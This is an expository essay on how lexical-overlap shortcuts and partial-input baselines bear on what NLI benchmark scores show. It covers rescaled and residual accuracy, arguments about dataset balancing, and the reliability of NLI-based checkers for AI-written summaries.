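A benchmark score can support some conclusions even if a similarity-only baseline beats chance on the benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) explains that a score supports a conclusion only together with assumptions, so validity belongs to a particular conclusion and not to the benchmark as a whole. The most modest conclusion is that the system would do about as well on new pairs from the same source. This conclusion requires enough test pairs, drawn at random and kept out of training, and a shortcut does not affect it. But a shortcut can undermine the further conclusion that the system scored well by drawing inferences.

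To show that overlap undermines that conclusion for a given system, a critic has to establish three things:

| Step | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The cue is available. | A baseline that sees only the cue beats the majority baseline. |
| The system uses the cue. | The system's answers change when the cue changes and the correct label does not. |
| The cue accounts for the score. | Accuracy falls substantially on comparable pairs where the cue is missing or misleading. |

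**Availability** is the easiest to show, but the baseline's input has to include the cue. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes an experiment in which the label of each SNLI pair was encoded in two code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. Neither word identified the label by itself. A model given both sentences could label every pair correctly, while a hypothesis-only baseline could not detect the cue. Lexical overlap is a naturally occurring cue of this kind, because measuring it requires both sentences. A benchmark can therefore pass a hypothesis-only check and still contain a strong overlap cue.

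Showing whether a system **uses** a cue requires an experiment on the system itself. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took 300 SNLI pairs that simple models had labelled correctly, mostly from cues in the hypothesis. They kept each hypothesis and edited the premise so that the correct label changed. RoBERTa labelled 76% to 90% of the edited pairs correctly for five of the six possible label changes, so it was clearly using the premise. For changes from neutral to entailment, it labelled only 42% correctly. With 50 pairs per type of change, that figure has a standard error of 7 points, but the gap between it and the other five is too large to be due to chance.

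Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea by replacing each premise with one from a random pair. The correct label for the new pair is almost always neutral, so a model that answered "entailment" or "contradiction" for the original should change its answer. They found that reliance on the hypothesis depended mainly on the dataset. When its prompt included more solved examples, GPT-3 was less likely to change its answer after the replacement, even though its accuracy on the ordinary test data rose.

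However, this method cannot detect reliance on overlap. A random premise shares few words with the hypothesis, so a program that measured only overlap would also stop predicting "entailment" and would appear to use the premise's meaning.

Critics most often neglect to measure how much a cue contributes to a model's score. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) gives an example from another task, in which a language model reads the log of a failed AI agent and names the step that caused the failure. In one set of logs, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step, so a rule that picked the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 58.8%. When Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps, its accuracy fell by 4.2 points, and none of its previously correct answers moved to the new last step with reasoning. Models trained on the benchmark's labels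 scored at least 99.7%, but the same change lowered their accuracy by 31 to 99 points. On the same benchmark, the cue explained most of the score for some trained models and almost none of it for GPT-4.1.

There is good evidence that MNLI contains an overlap cue and that BERT uses it, but it is uncertain how much overlap contributes to BERT's score. HANS shows how BERT handles pairs with complete overlap, but following the lexical overlap heuristic on such pairs could add only about half a point to its MNLI accuracy. Any larger contribution would have to come from partial overlap. The case is weaker still for current language models, because they did well on new pairs without known hypothesis cues.

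### Measuring a score from a better floor

Even if nobody has tested a system for shortcuts, researchers can report how far it improves on a simple baseline. If A is the system's accuracy and B is the baseline's, the rescaled score is:

rescaled score = (A − B) ÷ (1 − B)

A system's rescaled score is its accuracy minus the baseline's, divided by 1 minus the baseline's. The score is 0 for a system that only matches the baseline and 1 for a perfect one. With three labels, an accuracy of 90% is (0.90 − 0.333) ÷ 0.667, or 85% of the way from chance to perfect. A classifier using similarity and sentence length reached 50.4% on SNLI. Measured from that baseline, 90% is (0.90 − 0.504) ÷ 0.496, or 80% of the way to perfect. Measured from the hypothesis-only score of 69.0%, it is 68% of the way.

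Poliak and colleagues proposed the hypothesis-only baseline as a routine replacement for the majority baseline. The next table applies the formula to some of the best published accuracies they listed in 2018. SciTail is a benchmark built from school science questions, and SPR is one that a program derived from judgments about the participants in events. All figures are percentages:

| Benchmark | Majority baseline | Hypothesis-only | Best system | Rescaled from majority | Rescaled from hypothesis-only |
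|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 69.0 | 89.3 | 84 | 65 |
| SICK | 56.9 | 56.9 | 84.6 | 64 | 64 |
| SciTail | 60.0 | 66.6 | 77.3 | 43 | 32 |
| SPR | 65.4 | 86.6 | 80.6 | 44 | −44 |

How close a benchmark looks to being solved depends on which baseline its scores are compared with. SNLI looks much closer to solved than SICK against the majority baseline, but about as close against the hypothesis-only baseline, which never sees the premise. On SPR, the best published system scored below the hypothesis-only baseline.

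The rescaled score does not measure understanding. A system that understood every pair would also get the baseline's pairs right, but the formula gives it no credit for them. A system can also beat the baseline without understanding the pairs, by using a cue that the baseline does not use, such as particular words. According to Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, understanding the two sentences is sufficient for a high MNLI score but not necessary.

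### Accuracy on the pairs the baseline gets wrong

A more direct approach is to score the system only on the pairs that the baseline mislabels. Xu and Gao call this residual accuracy. Let G be the share of all pairs that only the system gets right, and L the share that only the baseline gets right. Pairs that both get right cancel out, so A − B = G − L. Residual accuracy is G ÷ (1 − B), which gives:

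rescaled score = residual accuracy − L ÷ (1 − B)

The two measures are equal only if the system gets every one of the baseline's pairs right. Gururangan and colleagues tested a neural network called DIIN, which scored 86.5% on SNLI, while a hypothesis-only baseline scored 67.0%. DIIN's rescaled score was 59%, but its residual accuracy was 72.7%. The difference comes from the pairs that the baseline got right and DIIN got wrong, about 4.4% of the test set.

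Two systems with equal accuracy can also be right on very different cases. In another of the benchmarks that Xu and Gao examined, GPT-4.1 and a simple word-based classifier each got 82 of 163 failures right, but only 36 of these were the same failures. Because their accuracies were equal, GPT-4.1's rescaled score was zero, even though it solved 46 of the 81 cases that the classifier missed.

Residual accuracy is useful because a model can't get any of the pairs the baseline gets wrong right by using the baseline's cue in the same way. But keeping only these pairs biases the measure, because wrong labels are more common among them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pairs are mislabeled. A baseline with 50.4% accuracy leaves 496 pairs, of which at most about 4% can be mislabeled. A model with 90% accuracy leaves 100 pairs, of which up to 20% can be mislabeled.

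Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this kind of selection with 18 models. They used each model in turn to remove the easy pairs from MNLI and SNLI and the easy questions from two other datasets. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model was used to filter it. Annotators disagreed more often about the labels of the remaining examples, and the ranking of the models changed depending on which one was the filter. Models built on the same pretrained model as the filter also lost more accuracy than others.

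The remaining pairs also contain cues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing contradiction pairs that contain "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailment pairs, so it becomes a cue for those labels. Researchers should therefore report accuracy on the remaining pairs beside the ordinary score, along with a new check of the labels.

### Whether overlap is a spurious cue

Calling overlap a shortcut assumes that a system should not depend on it. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) defends a strict version of this view, arguing that in a test of language understanding, no single feature should carry any information about the label. The word "amazing" is common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. On this view, if a benchmark has three labels, each label should be correct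 for a third of the examples with any given feature.

They also show why large datasets fail this standard. Suppose there are two labels, and writers associate a feature with one of them. If they discard a share r of the examples that pair the feature with the other label, the associated label makes up 1 ÷ (2 − r) of the remaining examples with that feature. If r is 10%, this is 52.6% instead of 50%. The difference is too small to detect in 100 such examples but is more than five standard errors in 10,000. Collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't remove it.

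In MNLI, 89% of pairs with complete overlap are entailments, which is about 58 standard errors above one third under Gardner and colleagues' test. This shows that writers caused the imbalance only if the rate would otherwise be one third, and there is no reason to expect that for overlap. Among sentence pairs that a program matched in news text and Wikipedia, overlap was also higher when one sentence entailed the other. It is also unclear whether their standard covers overlap. They mainly treat individual words as features, and concede that the choice of what counts as simple is somewhat arbitrary. Overlap is a relation between words in two sentences, and they expect combinations of features to carry legitimate information.

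Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, separates two properties that the strict view combines. A feature is informative if it predicts the label, and the label is invariant to the feature if changing the feature does not change the label. If reviewers like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" does not change the sentiment, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does. Eisenstein argues that only correlations like the one between "pizza" and positive reviews are worth removing, and that telling them apart from correlations like the one for "amazing" takes knowledge of the task.

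Overlap does not fit neatly into either kind. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, call it necessary but not sufficient for entailment. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing "doctor" with "guard" in the hypothesis makes it neutral. "Necessary" is too strong, because replacing a word with a synonym lowers overlap and keeps the label, and "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside" without sharing a word. Entailment requires a match in meaning, and shared words are evidence of that match.

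Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) object to balancing as a remedy in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*. Balancing single words leaves cues in combinations of words. In their example, the training set labels "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Each word is equally common with both labels, but a model can memorise the four phrases and then misjudge "not very good". Balancing every combination would leave nothing to learn. They add that readers rely on default assumptions whenever the context is incomplete, so a model without them would understand less. They accept that balancing can remove some harmful cues.

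Experiments by Joshi and colleagues support this objection for overlap. Removing information about overlap from RoBERTa's internal representations sharply reduced its accuracy on high-overlap non-entailments, while doing the same for an artificial punctuation cue did little harm. When they trained RoBERTa only on high-overlap pairs, with all labels equally common, it did poorly on low-overlap entailments. This result is weaker evidence against balancing, because the model had seen no low-overlap pairs in training.

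The strict standard is therefore good for test sets but poor for training sets. If overlap does not help predict the label in a test set, a similarity-only baseline scores no better than the majority baseline, and a system that does better must be using something other than overlap. But its score does not estimate how often it will be wrong on ordinary text, where overlap is evidence about the label. A model trained to ignore overlap would lose that evidence.

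### Checking a summary against its source

NLI can be used to check whether a source supports an AI-written summary or answer. The source is the premise, each sentence of the summary or answer is a hypothesis, and the checker accepts a sentence if it predicts entailment. Summaries reuse much of the source's wording, so supported and unsupported sentences can both have high overlap with the source.

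The 2026 tests by Adeola and by Rizwan and colleagues show that similarity scores are unreliable for this purpose. An embedding model nearly always gave a higher score to a copy with one altered fact than to a faithful rewrite, and BERTScore often failed to rate the correct summary above an incorrect one with high word overlap.

NLI models do better, but how much better depends on the test. Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with the MNLI development pairs whose coverage is above 80%. The accuracies, in percent, were:

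| Model | HANS: entailment | HANS: non-entailment | High-overlap MNLI: entailment | High-overlap MNLI: non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2 | 12.9 | 96.4 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9 | 56.2 | 97.1 | 93.6 |

They attribute the gap to grammatical structures in HANS that are rare in MNLI. The amount of overlap may also matter, since it is complete in HANS but often partial in the MNLI pairs. BERT's accuracy on SNLI non-entailments also fell sharply only when overlap was complete.

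To see what these rates would mean for a checker, suppose a summariser writes 1,000 high-overlap sentences and the source supports 900 of them:

| Checker | Unsupported sentences accepted (of 100) | Supported sentences rejected (of 900) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 0 | 90.0% |
| BERT-base, HANS rates | 87 | 7 | 90.6% |
| BERT-base, MNLI rates | 18 | 32 | 95.0% |
| RoBERTa-large, HANS rates | 44 | 1 | 95.5% |
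| RoBERTa-large, MNLI rates | 6 | 26 | 96.8% |

Accuracy is a poor guide here, because a checker that is 95.5% accurate lets through 44 false sentences, while one that is 95.0% accurate lets through only 18. Readers most need to know what share of unsupported sentences the checker catches when overlap is high. Developers can estimate this by taking a set of supported sentences, changing one fact in each, and counting how many altered versions the checker still accepts. They should also test faithful sentences whose wording differs from the source, because NLI models tend to reject entailments with low overlap. A checker with that fault would push a summariser towards copying its source.
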